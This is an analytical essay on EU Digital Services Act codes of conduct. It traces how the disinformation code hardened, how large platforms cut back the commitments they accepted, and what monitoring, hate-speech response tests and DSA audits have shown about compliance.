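The DSA repeatedly calls its codes voluntary. Recital 103 protects "the freedom of interested parties to decide whether to participate", but adds that in certain circumstances it is important for very large platforms to adhere to specific codes. Under recital 104, if a platform refuses an invitation to join a code "without proper explanations", the Commission may take the refusal into account when deciding whether the platform has broken the law.

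After Twitter left the disinformation code in May 2023, Vander Maelen and Griffin asked in *Twitter's retreat from the Code of Practice on Disinformation* whether legally voluntary codes had become compulsory in practice. They argue that Articles 34 and 35 are so vague that the Commission has wide discretion over what counts as an adequate response to a risk. Joining a code is one of the few responses that the Act names as potentially appropriate. Refusing an invitation to join, or failing an audit after joining, can help to establish an infringement, so a cautious platform will join and comply. They also cite Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, who acknowledged that the code was voluntary but warned that Twitter's compliance with EU law would now receive vigorous and urgent scrutiny.

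Griffin went further in 2024, calling participation "all but inescapable" for very large platforms and the wording of recital 103 "paradoxical and arguably disingenuous". Interface, which cites Tahireh Panahi and Andressa de Bittencourt Siqueira's *Soft Law, Hardcore?* (2024) on the "hardening of soft law", thinks the codes are hardened most by the Commission's power to penalise a platform for failing in its duties on systemic risk.

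Recital 104 leaves platforms more room to refuse than Griffin's phrase suggests. In EU law, recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot create a duty on their own. This one applies only when a platform turns down the Commission's invitation without a proper explanation, so it does not cover a platform that replies with a serious account of its own measures. The Commission could weigh an unexplained refusal, but it would still have to prove that the platform had broken one of its duties under the Act.

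Whether the codes are voluntary in substance depends on what the Commission accepts as a proper explanation. They are voluntary if a platform can say that it deals with the same risk in a different way and the Commission judges that way on its merits, but not if the Commission accepts only a close copy of the code. The statute doesn't specify which approach applies, and the Commission's conduct had not made this clear by late 2025. Interface reported in November of that year that Jourová's warning had not yet had any consequences, partly because nobody had audited the codes.

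Google and Microsoft dropped their fact-checking commitments in 2025 but stayed in the code. "All but inescapable" therefore looks too strong for individual commitments, though it may still be right about membership.

### Bargaining over lawful speech

Codes also raise the question of who should make these rules. Much disinformation is lawful, and a parliament that wanted platforms to make it less visible would have to define it, debate the definition in public and defend the result in court. Under a code, companies and officials can negotiate measures against the same posts without a vote.

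Griffin objects that contested rules on speech, media freedom and public health may emerge in this way from informal talks between companies, with great influence from the Commission and other unelected regulators. The Commission published detailed guidance on what the 2022 disinformation code should contain before companies agreed it. According to Griffin, participants generally understood that the Commission would not accept a code that fell short of its expectations. Vander Maelen and Griffin warn that the threat of proceedings could push companies into "voluntarily" suppressing content that is legal but politically controversial. The concern is older than the DSA, and Griffin quotes a 2002 study of the EU's first data protection directive that used the term "quasi-self-regulation" for supposedly voluntary codes that needed an authority's assessment or approval.

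Defenders of the system can reply that the ordinary checks still apply. Independent auditors examine what platforms do. The Commission can't fine anyone without finding a breach of the DSA, and the Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the DSA and change or cancel any fine. Article 35 tells platforms to give particular consideration to fundamental rights when they choose their measures. Users can challenge the removal of their posts through complaint procedures that the DSA requires.

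These checks protect platforms better than they protect people who post. An auditor tests whether a platform kept its promise, without judging whether the promise was proper. If a platform had promised to make certain lawful posts less visible, an auditor could mark it down for not demoting enough of them. If a company gives way to an informal warning, there is no Commission decision for a court to review. A user can contest the removal of a post, but the platform may have rewritten its terms of service to match the code, which would make the removal consistent with its rules.

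Courts are also slow. Griffin notes that the GDPR had applied for five years before a series of rulings established that Meta lacked a valid legal basis for its targeted advertising. She adds that when a law is vague, courts often look to the industry's existing practice to decide what it requires, a problem the sociologist Lauren Edelman calls "legal endogeneity". A code could therefore influence the judges who are supposed to act as a check on it.

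Griffin is nevertheless cautiously in favour of codes, because the alternatives have similar faults. If nobody adds detail to Articles 34 and 35, platforms will define the risks themselves and may choose the convenient ones. If the Commission adds it alone, an executive body decides how the law requires platforms to handle speech. A code can at least involve other people. This argument holds only if those people have real influence, and Interface describes civil society's involvement so far as difficult, "if not a checkbox exercise".

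The Act provides a stronger safeguard for the Commission's own guidelines than for codes. Article 35 requires the Commission to hold a public consultation before it issues guidelines on reducing a particular risk. For a code on the same risk, Article 45 allows but does not require the Commission to invite civil society groups to take part. Extending the consultation duty to codes would let people outside the negotiations see and criticise a draft before platforms began to apply it, though it would not replace a parliamentary vote.

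## The disinformation code: three versions and what platforms signed

The EU's disinformation code has existed in three forms. Companies signed a short voluntary text in 2018 and a much longer, stricter one in 2022. The 2022 text gained legal effect on 1 July 2025, when it became a code of conduct under the DSA. Shortly before that, the largest platforms dropped almost a third of the measures they had accepted.

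### A code that companies drafted

In 2018 the Commission convened a forum to produce the code. Platforms and advertising associations wrote the text, while a "sounding board" from the media, universities and civil society could only advise. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed in October 2018. Microsoft joined in May 2019 and TikTok in June 2020, according to the European Commission's *2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022).

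The *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* of 2018 had 15 commitments on advertising revenue, political advertising, fake accounts, tools for users and research. Much of the wording was loose. For example, signatories promised "reasonable efforts towards devising approaches" to disclosing advertisements about social issues, including a working definition of them. European Commission staff noted in the *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) that only Facebook had produced a definition.

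A company could drop any commitment at any time by notifying the Commission and the other signatories. Even so, every platform except Twitter had accepted all the commitments, which were so vague that companies had little reason to refuse them. Twitter declined two, one on helping users judge doubtful news and one on prioritizing trustworthy content.

### Why the signatories rewrote it

The sounding board rejected the text before anyone had signed it. In a statement that the European Court of Auditors later quoted, the board said the text contained "no clear and meaningful commitments" and no means of monitoring or enforcement.

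Later reviewers largely agreed. ERGA, a group of national media regulators, helped the Commission monitor the code in 2019. ERGA (2020) reported that nobody could independently verify the companies' reports, that the measures were too general, and that important services such as TikTok and WhatsApp were missing. It recommended co-regulation with a formal backstop.

In its own assessment in September 2020, the European Commission added that the code lacked clear performance indicators. The signatories had promised to choose an outside organisation to review their yearly reports but never managed to engage one. The only sanction was expulsion, which depended on companies being willing to expel a peer. When the Commission presented the assessment, Věra Jourová said, "The time has come to go beyond self-regulatory measures", as EUbusiness reported.

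In 2021 the European Court of Auditors observed that these evaluations had not led to any change in the code. At the time of the audit, the Commission had not given signatories a new reporting template. The auditors concluded that platforms were not being held accountable.

The European Commission (2021) published guidance for revising the code in May 2021, after it had proposed the DSA. It advised very large platforms to join a stronger code in anticipation of their new duties under the DSA, and described the revision as "not only a provisional step". The Commission therefore wanted the code to prepare companies for the DSA and then remain in place under it. Signatories could still choose their commitments, but in principle they should not opt out of relevant ones, and they should publicly justify any they declined.

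The timing supports the bargaining account of how codes harden. Critics had made much the same complaints since September 2018, but the companies rewrote the text only once the DSA was on the way. However, the drafting group had also changed to include fact-checkers and civil society groups as prospective signatories, and they probably would have pushed for stricter wording even without the DSA.

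Thirty-four signatories presented the new code on 16 June 2022. It contained 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, and set up a public website for reports and a permanent task force, which the Commission chairs.

### One promise in three versions

The promise to work with fact-checkers shows how much the code changed. In 2018 it was part of commitment 12, on research. Signatories agreed to support "good faith independent efforts to track Disinformation", including a planned network of fact-checkers, and to share data or form partnerships "if relevant and possible". The 2022 code gave fact-checking its own chapter.

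| | 2018 code | 2022 code | Code of conduct since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Support efforts to track disinformation, including a network of fact-checkers | Use fact-checkers' work consistently, in every member state and language | Same as 2022 |
| Specific measures | None | Agreements covering every member state, fair payment, labels or similar tools, a shared repository of fact-checks | Same as 2022 |
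| Reporting | A yearly report that "may include" efforts to support fact-checkers | Countries and languages covered, use of fact-checks in each member state, estimated effect on users | Same as 2022 |
| Outside check | A review that never took place | Monitoring by the Commission and the task-force | A yearly independent audit of very large platforms as well |

Part of the new wording came from the Commission. Its staff wrote in 2020 that fact-checking needed "full coverage of all EU Member States and languages", and commitment 31 of the 2022 code repeats the phrase almost word for word. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission complained that false claims resurfaced on other platforms because there was no central repository of fact-checks, and signatories promised to create one in measure 31.3. This supports Griffin's view that the Commission can shape codes that companies formally write themselves.

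Suppose a video platform pays fact-checkers in 20 of the EU's 27 member states. This would easily have met its commitment under the 2018 text but would fall short under the 2022 text. Its report should then show which seven countries were missing, but the shortfall would have no legal consequence in itself. Since July 2025, the shortfall can also lead to a negative audit opinion, which the platform can avoid by finding fact-checkers in the other seven countries or by withdrawing from the commitment.

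When the code became a code of conduct, signatories made only technical amendments and minimal changes to the preamble, according to *The Code*, on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's website. The preamble makes it slightly harder to drop a measure than it was in 2018. A signatory must now discuss the change with the task-force and explain why the measure has ceased to be "relevant, pertinent and practicable", though the task-force cannot veto the change.

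### Twitter's exit

A company that signs the 2022 code files a subscription document listing the commitments and measures it accepts, according to the Hoover Institution, an American think tank. Twitter filed one in June 2022, a few months before Elon Musk bought the company. In early 2023, it was the only major platform that did not send a complete report, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023).

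On 26 May 2023 Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, announced that Twitter had left the disinformation code. "You can run but you can't hide," he wrote, adding that fighting disinformation would be a legal obligation under the DSA from 25 August and that his teams would be ready to enforce it (DW, 2023). On 5 June Jourová told reporters that Twitter had chosen "confrontation" (Euronews, 2023).

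Any signatory may leave the code by giving notice, so both commissioners relied on the DSA instead. A new owner's wish for looser rules on the platform is a more likely explanation for the exit than audit risk, because audits of the code were still two years away.

That September, Jourová called the company, by then renamed X, the biggest source of disinformation, according to DW's *EU says Elon Musk's X is biggest source of disinformation* (2023). We can't tell from her remark whether leaving the code made X worse, because X may have had more disinformation than its rivals while it was still a signatory.

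### What the other platforms dropped

Before the conversion, signatories could revise their subscriptions, and the official assessment of the code would be based on the revised versions. On 22 January 2025 the Commission published the new documents from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares them with the 2022 versions. The organisation promotes democracy and is a signatory, so it has an interest in a strong code, but anyone can check its comparison against the published documents.

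Democracy Reporting International counted how many of 132 measures each of the companies' eleven services had accepted. These were the 128 measures plus four commitments that the organization also treated as measures.

| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
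| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |
| Messenger | 34 | 31 | −9% |
| Average | 76.8 | 52.8 | −31% |

The average number of accepted measures on fact-checking fell the most, by 64 percent, from 6.6 to 2.4. Measures on political advertising fell by 55 percent and those on support for researchers by 52 percent. All the platforms abandoned commitment 27, which was to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers seeking access to data. The DSA's rules on access may have made that commitment look redundant, although the European Digital Media Observatory had already begun work on the body.

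No platform could be expected to reach 132, because some measures are for fact-checkers or other kinds of signatory and some don't suit every service. The average gives every measure equal weight, so a promise to attend meetings counts as much as a promise to pay fact-checkers. It also gives each service equal weight, whatever its size. Microsoft's three services account for 46 percent of all the subscriptions lost, and Meta's four for only 15 percent. The count leaves out Twitter, which had accepted measures in 2022 but accepted none by 2025.

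The headline figure also understates the cuts in measures aimed directly at disinformation. Many of the remaining subscriptions are in the chapters on reporting, the website and the task-force, which cover how the code is run. Without those three chapters, the average falls by 44 percent, from 44.5 measures to 24.8.

### The platforms' reasons and the critics' answers

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, argued that fact-checking as the code describes it was "not proportionate to LinkedIn's risk profile", according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*. Democracy Reporting International replies that in its own 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn rated election misinformation as likely, its severity as critical and the overall risk as high. LinkedIn also listed work with external fact-checkers there as an existing safeguard.

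This answer undermines LinkedIn's claim about its risk profile but is weaker against its other argument, that its current measures are enough. A company can consider a risk serious and still think that fact-checking in every EU language is excessive. But it should then explain why a smaller programme works, and the code's reporting indicators would have been a convenient way to do so.

Google said it dropped fact-checking on Search and YouTube because the commitments were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable", which is nearly the code's own test for dropping a measure. It said it offered other tools for judging the accuracy of information but did not name them in its subscription document. The explanation is thin because Google didn't say what had changed since it accepted commitments on fact-checking in 2022.

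LinkedIn also cited "auditing challenges" when it left commitments on media literacy and safe design, arguing that such terms were too vague. Democracy Reporting International answers that each commitment comes with indicators, such as how many times users saw a media literacy tool, and is easier to audit than the DSA's general duties. LinkedIn has a point, because the indicators specify what to count but not how much is enough. The preamble lets very large platforms give auditors the benchmarks that the platforms use to judge their own compliance. *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Jahangir, 2025) quotes Stephan Mündges of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, who sees considerable "wiggle room" in this arrangement. Vague terms may therefore help a platform in an audit as often as they hurt it.

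The fact-checking commitments present a different audit problem because they are quite precise. An auditor can count the countries and languages a platform covers, and a platform that misses a few has clearly failed. In the audit-risk account, a demanding promise with a clear test can be as risky as a vague one.

Democracy Reporting International considered WhatsApp and Messenger to be outside the DSA in principle, and these two apps made the smallest cuts. This fits the idea that audits drove the withdrawals, but the evidence is weak because both apps had accepted few measures to begin with and Meta's other services also made relatively small cuts.

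Google, Microsoft and TikTok left all the commitments on political advertising because they ban such advertisements. Critics reply that a platform can't enforce a ban without deciding which advertisements are political, and the code was meant to produce a common definition. During the Romanian elections, Democracy Reporting International found political actors getting around TikTok's ban. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing figures on how it enforces the ban, which would preserve some of the transparency without the obligation. Having a ban is the most reasonable of the reasons the platforms gave when it comes to measures such as labelling permitted political advertisements, but it doesn't justify leaving the measures on definitions and enforcement.

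TikTok said it would carry out the fact-checking measures it kept "provided that other signatories providing similar services do the same". Meta kept most of its fact-checking measures but said it would continue to assess whether the chapter should apply to Facebook and Instagram. Two weeks earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had announced the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta planned to replace it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate comments on misleading posts.

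If Meta withdraws, TikTok can do the same without breaching its commitments, because its subscription makes them conditional. This is the free-rider problem that Segerson and Miceli modelled. The remaining coverage is therefore more fragile than the count suggests.

### Text, legal effect and coverage

The code's text hardened considerably between 2018 and 2022 and has hardly changed since. The 2022 version replaced "if relevant and possible" with coverage of every member state and corresponding indicators. As of December 2026, no later version was known. The signatories have kept reporting, and the European Commission notes that they have published their first reports since the conversion. Publishing reports does not show that the signatories did what the reports describe, and Mündges and Park's scores for the first reports under the 2022 code were not encouraging.

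In February 2025, the Commission and the Board approved converting the disinformation code into a DSA code, which increased its legal effect from that July. Platforms had already reduced the number of measures they accepted, but the code still met the DSA's design conditions. Hermanns reports that the Commission and the Board asked signatories to develop the code's rapid response system for elections and crises and its indicators of how much disinformation circulates.

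It is unclear how much of the code a platform must sign to benefit from it. According to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), "full adherence" may count as an appropriate measure against risk. The code's preamble refers instead to signing every measure "relevant and pertinent" to a service, and the platform makes the first judgement of what is relevant. LinkedIn accepts 47 of the 132 measures and could claim full adherence on that basis. If the Commission accepted such claims, platforms would get the benefit of the code while keeping only the parts they chose.

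The number of signatories rose from 34 in June 2022 to 42 in February 2025, but 27 of the 42 were fact-checkers, civil society and research groups, or technology suppliers. These organisations can help monitor platforms, but they don't run the large services where disinformation spreads. Neither does the newest known signatory, QuotaClimat, a French group concerned with climate information. Torrente (2026) announced in October, in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*, that the group had joined at the Commission's invitation.

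The code's coverage of large platforms has shrunk, because one company has left and the rest have accepted fewer measures. Those that remain may still promise more in total than they did in 2018, since one specific measure can commit a platform to more than several vague ones. But Google now promises less on fact-checking. Under the first code, in 2018, it agreed to support a network of fact-checkers where relevant and possible, and it has now left the fact-checking chapter entirely.

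No second round of cuts had become public by December 2026. Meta's decision matters most because TikTok's remaining promises depend on it. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reported in September that Meta's expansion of Community Notes was under scrutiny. Mündges argues that if Meta does replace fact-checkers in Europe, it will have to show under the DSA that the notes work.

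## What monitoring found under the disinformation and hate speech codes

A platform can accept a commitment and then do little about it. Outsiders could check whether it answers the code's reporting questions, how quickly it responds to flagged problems, and whether its users see less harmful content as a result. Researchers have mostly studied reporting under the disinformation code, while the Commission has mostly tested response speed under the hate speech code. There is hardly any evidence on whether either code reduces the harmful content users see.

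### The first reports under the 2022 code

The 2022 disinformation code includes questions about most of its measures. Signatories answer some by describing what they did and others with figures, often for each member state. Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published their first answers in early 2023, in reports that ran to 859 pages.

Mündges and Park led a group of researchers who graded these answers measure by measure. Two people coded each chapter independently, and the lead authors settled disagreements. A response scored 1 (poor) if it lacked major details or did not address the question, 2 (adequate) if it partly answered it, and 3 (good) if it was complete and relevant. The researchers also recorded whether explanations or figures were missing.

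| Company | Measures with missing explanations | Measures with missing data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| All except Twitter | 49% | 58% | 2.0 |

These percentages come from a strict test. An explanation counted as missing if it left out even one relevant aspect, and data counted as missing if the method behind them was unsuitable. The 49 percent therefore includes many partial answers as well as blank ones.

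The individual examples are more damaging than the averages. Instagram responded to a question about tools that help users think critically about what they read by describing a campaign on privacy settings and screen time. Meta wrote "we know this program is working" about its labels for fact-checked posts but offered little evidence. Microsoft gave figures for only four of the twelve manipulative tactics on the reporting form. It estimated the use of fake followers on LinkedIn by counting fake accounts that followed someone, so an account that followed 500 people counted once.

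TikTok reported that fake accounts amounted to 0.0067 percent of its monthly users, while Meta estimated about 5 percent for its platforms, roughly 750 times as high. Mündges and Park call TikTok's figure implausibly low. The two companies may have counted different things, but if so, their figures can't be compared, and allowing comparison was one reason for having a common form.

The chapter on support for researchers scored lowest, at 1.6, followed by fact-checking, at 1.7. Two years later, platforms made some of their deepest cuts to commitments in these two chapters. Poor reporting may have been an early sign that they didn't value these commitments. But they also heavily cut their commitments in the political advertising chapter, which had the highest score, 2.2. That score is based on few answers because three of the five companies had already opted out of most of the chapter.

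Mündges and Park tested whether answers were complete and checked their accuracy only where other evidence made it doubtful. As a result, a platform that did useful work would score 1 if it described that work badly, and a detailed answer could score 3 even if it was inaccurate.

### Whether reporting improved

The next broad evaluation, EDMO BELUX's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, covers reports on January to June 2024. Researchers in the European Digital Media Observatory's national and regional hubs assessed seven services run by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok against eight commitments on media literacy, labels, researchers and fact-checkers. They also compared some claims with outside sources and surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries.

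The evaluators found compliance "inconsistent". TikTok had made some progress on access for researchers and published the number of researchers in each member state who used its tools, but the application process remained complicated. Google described its fact-checking panels and the experiments it ran to test them. Meta disclosed almost nothing about how its labels affected users, apart from how often people decided not to share content after seeing a warning. Microsoft's compliance was the weakest throughout, though the evaluators advised interpreting that result in light of the particular risks of its services.

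The experts in the survey thought the platforms' efforts were very limited and often superficial. Their answers are evidence of how the programmes look to people who work with them. Nobody surveyed users, so the evidence about how the programmes affect them is weaker.

*The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), covers only the code's chapter on fact-checking and the second half of 2024. The network found that LinkedIn relied on one partner for all of Europe. It rated Meta's programme best in class in many respects but doubted that it would last. TikTok used fact-checkers mainly to help moderators decide what to do with posts, so users saw little of their work.

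The two evaluations disagree about Google. The observatory's researchers, working mainly from Google's own account, considered its approach to fact-checking relatively systematic. EFCSN found that YouTube had made no effort to build fact-checking into its service, and that Google had removed a feature that displayed fact-checks in search results. The evaluations differ partly because Google withdrew from the chapter between them. But Google had the best average score in the 2023 reports, so good reporting evidently doesn't show that a company intends to keep its commitments.

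No trend can be calculated from these studies because each used its own scale and the later ones covered fewer commitments. The same complaints recur, especially about missing national figures and the lack of data on how measures affect users. TikTok's figures on researchers are an improvement, but there is no good evidence that reporting as a whole got better between 2023 and 2025.

The three critical evaluations are also not fully independent, because the evaluators belong to a small circle. Park worked at the European Digital Media Observatory, which sits on the code's task-force, and Mündges has since spoken for EFCSN. Fact-checkers have a financial interest in the chapter in which platforms promise to pay them. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and anyone can check them against the platforms' reports.

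Monitoring has become more regular, although the observatory's hubs have chosen different subjects. Moreno Castro, Paisana and colleagues' *Annual report on monitoring activities of the Code of Practice of Disinformation* follows the media literacy commitment in Spain and Portugal. The French hub DE FACTO's *Annual report on compliance with the Code of Practice against Disinformation* covers the major platforms from September 2024 to June 2025. In Germany, GADMO's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) examines how platforms present and carry out their responsibilities in a year of several elections. The reports would be far more useful together if they used a shared scale.

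In March 2026 the platforms published their first reports since the disinformation code became a code of conduct under the DSA. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), the reports cover July to December 2025 and include special chapters on elections and the war in Ukraine. The Commission did not grade them.

Some answers in these reports are thin because the platforms no longer make certain commitments. One measure calls for companies to give independent auditors access to their services and data, partly so that the auditors can confirm the companies' own figures on advertising and disinformation. TikTok reported that it had not subscribed to this measure. When asked whether it had taken new steps under the commitment to deliver reports, Google answered "yes" and listed only the delivery of its seventh report.

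### Timing the response to hate speech

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed the first hate speech code with the Commission in May 2016. They promised to review most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. This promise was much easier to test than the disinformation code's early ones, because an outsider can send a notice and time the response.

The test works like mystery shopping. Charities and public bodies that know the subject look for posts they believe are illegal, report them to the platform, and record when it responds and what it does. They use the reporting tools that the DSA requires platforms to offer everyone. In the current version, they are called monitoring reporters, and the test lasts at most six weeks.

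Seven monitoring rounds took place under the original code. The share of notices that platforms reviewed within 24 hours reportedly rose from about 40 percent in 2016 to about 90 percent in 2020, then fell to about 64 percent in 2022. By these figures, the platforms missed their target in the first round but met it in the last, despite the decline.

The early rise fits both the bargaining and the learning accounts. Companies were trying to show that a law was unnecessary, and they were also gaining practice at handling notices. The later fall is harder to explain with the learning account, which predicts continued improvement. The bargaining account could explain it if companies expected the DSA, then moving through the legislature, to pass whatever they did, since good results could no longer prevent it. Otherwise, that account would seem to predict greater effort during this period. This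 explanation is speculative, since the platforms tested and the kinds of post reported may also have changed between rounds.

The revised hate speech code became a code of conduct under the DSA in January 2025. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) states that platforms commit to reviewing a majority, "at least 50%", of the monitoring reporters' notices within 24 hours. The minimum has therefore not risen since 2016, and it is well below what the platforms reportedly achieved in 2020. The main change is legal, because DSA audits now cover the code's commitments.

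The first test under the revised hate speech code ran from early November to mid-December 2025. All twelve signatories agreed to take part, but only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received relevant notices. X had left the disinformation code in 2023 but is a signatory to the hate speech code. The Commission concluded that the platforms had met their commitment to review most notices within 24 hours, and that overall they told those who sent the notices what they had decided.

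Every tested platform except X classed a significant share of the cases as disputed or mistaken. Many of the mistakes seem to have happened because reporters used the wrong channel. Excluding these cases can change whether a platform passes. A hypothetical platform that receives 100 notices and reviews 45 within a day fails. If it can classify 20 of the late ones as errors and exclude them, it has reviewed 45 of 80, or 56 percent, and passes. X's lack of disputes is ambiguous, since a platform may accept a reporter's judgement or simply not bother to contest it.

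The European Commission warns that the method has changed too much for the 2025 results to be compared with earlier ones. We therefore can't tell whether the platforms recovered from the 2022 decline or whether gaining legal effect made the code work better.

Even a reliable result would measure only how quickly platforms review posts. A platform that reviewed 60 of 100 illegal posts within a day would meet the target even if it wrongly left all of them online, while one that took 30 hours to review each post and removed every one would fail. A tight deadline can also encourage moderators to remove lawful posts, and a test that uses only posts the reporters think are illegal would not detect this.

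### How much an audit proves

Audits were supposed to fill some of these gaps. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the reports on 23 services, including the first audits of the hate speech code. KPMG is an accounting firm that audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in the system's reputation.

Seven very large platforms have signed the hate speech code. The table sets their first audit results beside the late-2025 test.

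| Platform | First audit of the hate speech code | Notices in the late-2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Negative | Yes |
| Facebook and Instagram | No overall opinion, because of Commission investigations | Yes |
| TikTok | Commitments not yet included | Yes |
| X | No opinion on the code | Yes |
| LinkedIn | Positive with comments | No |
| Snapchat | Positive with comments | No |

No platform has both a favourable audit and a test result. LinkedIn and Snapchat satisfied their auditors but received no relevant notices, and of the five platforms that received notices, only YouTube got an overall audit opinion. Auditors who gave opinions on individual commitments were positive about terms and conditions, cooperation and awareness campaigns. Their opinions were more mixed on reviewing and removing illegal posts, the main purpose of the code.

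YouTube's negative audit opinion was based on two reports from trusted flaggers, expert organisations whose notices platforms must prioritise under the DSA. The auditor, EY, examined the period from 20 January to 31 May 2025 and found that YouTube had handled both reports too slowly. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), EY judged the delay by YouTube's own internal benchmark. YouTube improved its process in March 2025, but EY did not test the new version.

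EY gave a negative finding if the error rate exceeded 5 percent, a control worked for less than 95 percent of the period, or there was some other serious failing. If the error rate was the reason for this finding, the two late notices must have come from a group of fewer than 40. That is enough to show that the process sometimes fails, but too few to measure how well YouTube handles hate speech in general. EY also used a deadline that YouTube had set for itself, so a platform with a slower deadline might have passed with the same two notices.

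The overall opinions are even less informative. EY found that Google's five audited services complied with 331 of 352 obligations, or 94 percent. All five still received a negative overall opinion, because the Commission's rules require one whenever a single obligation gets a negative finding. Google's objection that this gives an inaccurate picture is reasonable. KPMG counted 19 negative overall opinions among 23 services, so the overall opinion barely distinguishes one service from another.

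Opinions on individual obligations look more useful. Between the first and second years of audits, the positive share rose from 72 to 79 percent and the negative share fell from 11 to 6 percent. Some platforms surely improved, and Google had fixed 18 of its 21 negative findings by the time it published its response. But the second year also included four services that did not have to be audited in the first.

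Withheld opinions also complicate the trend. KPMG's three categories (positive, positive with comments, and negative) add up to 100 percent, so they appear to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor gives 80 positive and 20 negative opinions one year, then declines to judge ten of the failed obligations the next, the positive share rises from 80 to 89 percent even though the platform has changed nothing.

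Something similar happened at X. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, an article for the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, covers two audits of the company. In the first, FTI Consulting found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation systems, moderation and advertising affected risks to society. X also left borderline posts online but showed them to fewer people, and FTI criticised the company for treating this policy purely as a safeguard when it might itself create risks. FTI was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk in that first year.

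X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission was already investigating the same matters and might disagree with the auditor. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where an investigation is open. BDO followed that advice, so the second-year audit reached no conclusions on the duties where FTI had made adverse findings.

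X changed auditors after FTI criticized it, and other platforms can see that. X may also have had other reasons, and changing auditors is legal. Some EU audit rules require it, to prevent firms from growing too close to their clients. But companies choose and pay their own DSA auditors, and Albert asks whether this has already led to "audit capture".

The auditors argue that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen, which could make their conclusions wrong. That would justify a cautious opinion with the gaps clearly marked, but it is a weaker reason for giving no opinion, because outside scrutiny is most valuable when a serious problem is suspected. Auditors also treat investigations inconsistently. KPMG found that X received no negative opinions on individual obligations but a negative overall opinion because so many investigations were open, while the auditors of Facebook and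 Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

Critical auditors do not always lose their clients. In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the site's reasons and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). But the case also shows that a platform can receive the same negative finding twice without changing the policy behind it.

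Most auditors of systemic-risk duties have focused on procedure. Albert reviewed the first 19 audit reports and found that auditors mainly checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to some response. At least three auditors recommended clearer rules on when to assess a new feature before launch. They did not say that the platform should have assessed any particular feature, which would have required them to decide how large a risk must be to warrant an assessment.

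Codes could help here because their measures are more precise, so auditors have something to count. This is one of the better arguments for linking codes to the DSA, but it holds only if platforms stay subscribed to those measures.

The third audit cycle, which covers 2025 and 2026, is the first to include the disinformation code, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Platforms were publishing their audit reports in late 2026, but some were still missing on 1 December, so it is too early to say how the disinformation commitments fared as a group. When the remaining reports appear, the number of withheld opinions will matter as much as the number of negative ones, especially for platforms under investigation.

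The Commission has mostly acted on matters outside the codes. According to KPMG, it had concluded three DSA cases that began with requests for information by January 2026. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people using sensitive data, and X was fined €120 million for breaching transparency duties. The audits of the hate speech code had not yet led to a known penalty.

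### The missing measurements of harm

Platforms publish figures about their own activity, but it is hard to tell from them how much harm remains. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. Scott and Jahangir point out that it was unclear whether this was all the AI-generated content on the platform. If the figure doubles next year, TikTok may have become better at finding such videos, or users may have uploaded twice as many.

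Signatories of the disinformation code promised "structural indicators" that would show whether the code reduced the spread of disinformation, both on each platform and across the EU. The first set was due within nine months of signing. Mündges and Park found that the working group missed that deadline without producing a workable proposal. The indicators were still unfinished in 2025.

The company TrustLab ran a pilot study in three countries. It searched platforms for keywords associated with disinformation and measured what share of the results was false or misleading. The method allows comparisons between platforms, but people mostly see what a platform recommends to them and seldom search for such terms. A platform could therefore score better by cleaning up its search results without changing its recommendations.

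The European Digital Media Observatory proposed a broader set of indicators, covering the sources and audience of disinformation as well as its prevalence. Mündges and Park considered some of these indicators too vague and others redundant, because the code already asked for the same information. Measuring disinformation is difficult mainly because somebody must decide what counts as disinformation in every EU language, then apply that definition to a fair sample of what people see.

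Measuring illegal hate speech has the same problem in a milder form, since national criminal law at least defines it. The monitoring reporters choose which posts to flag, so their notices are not a representative sample. A platform could respond to every notice within an hour even as the total amount of hate speech on it grew.

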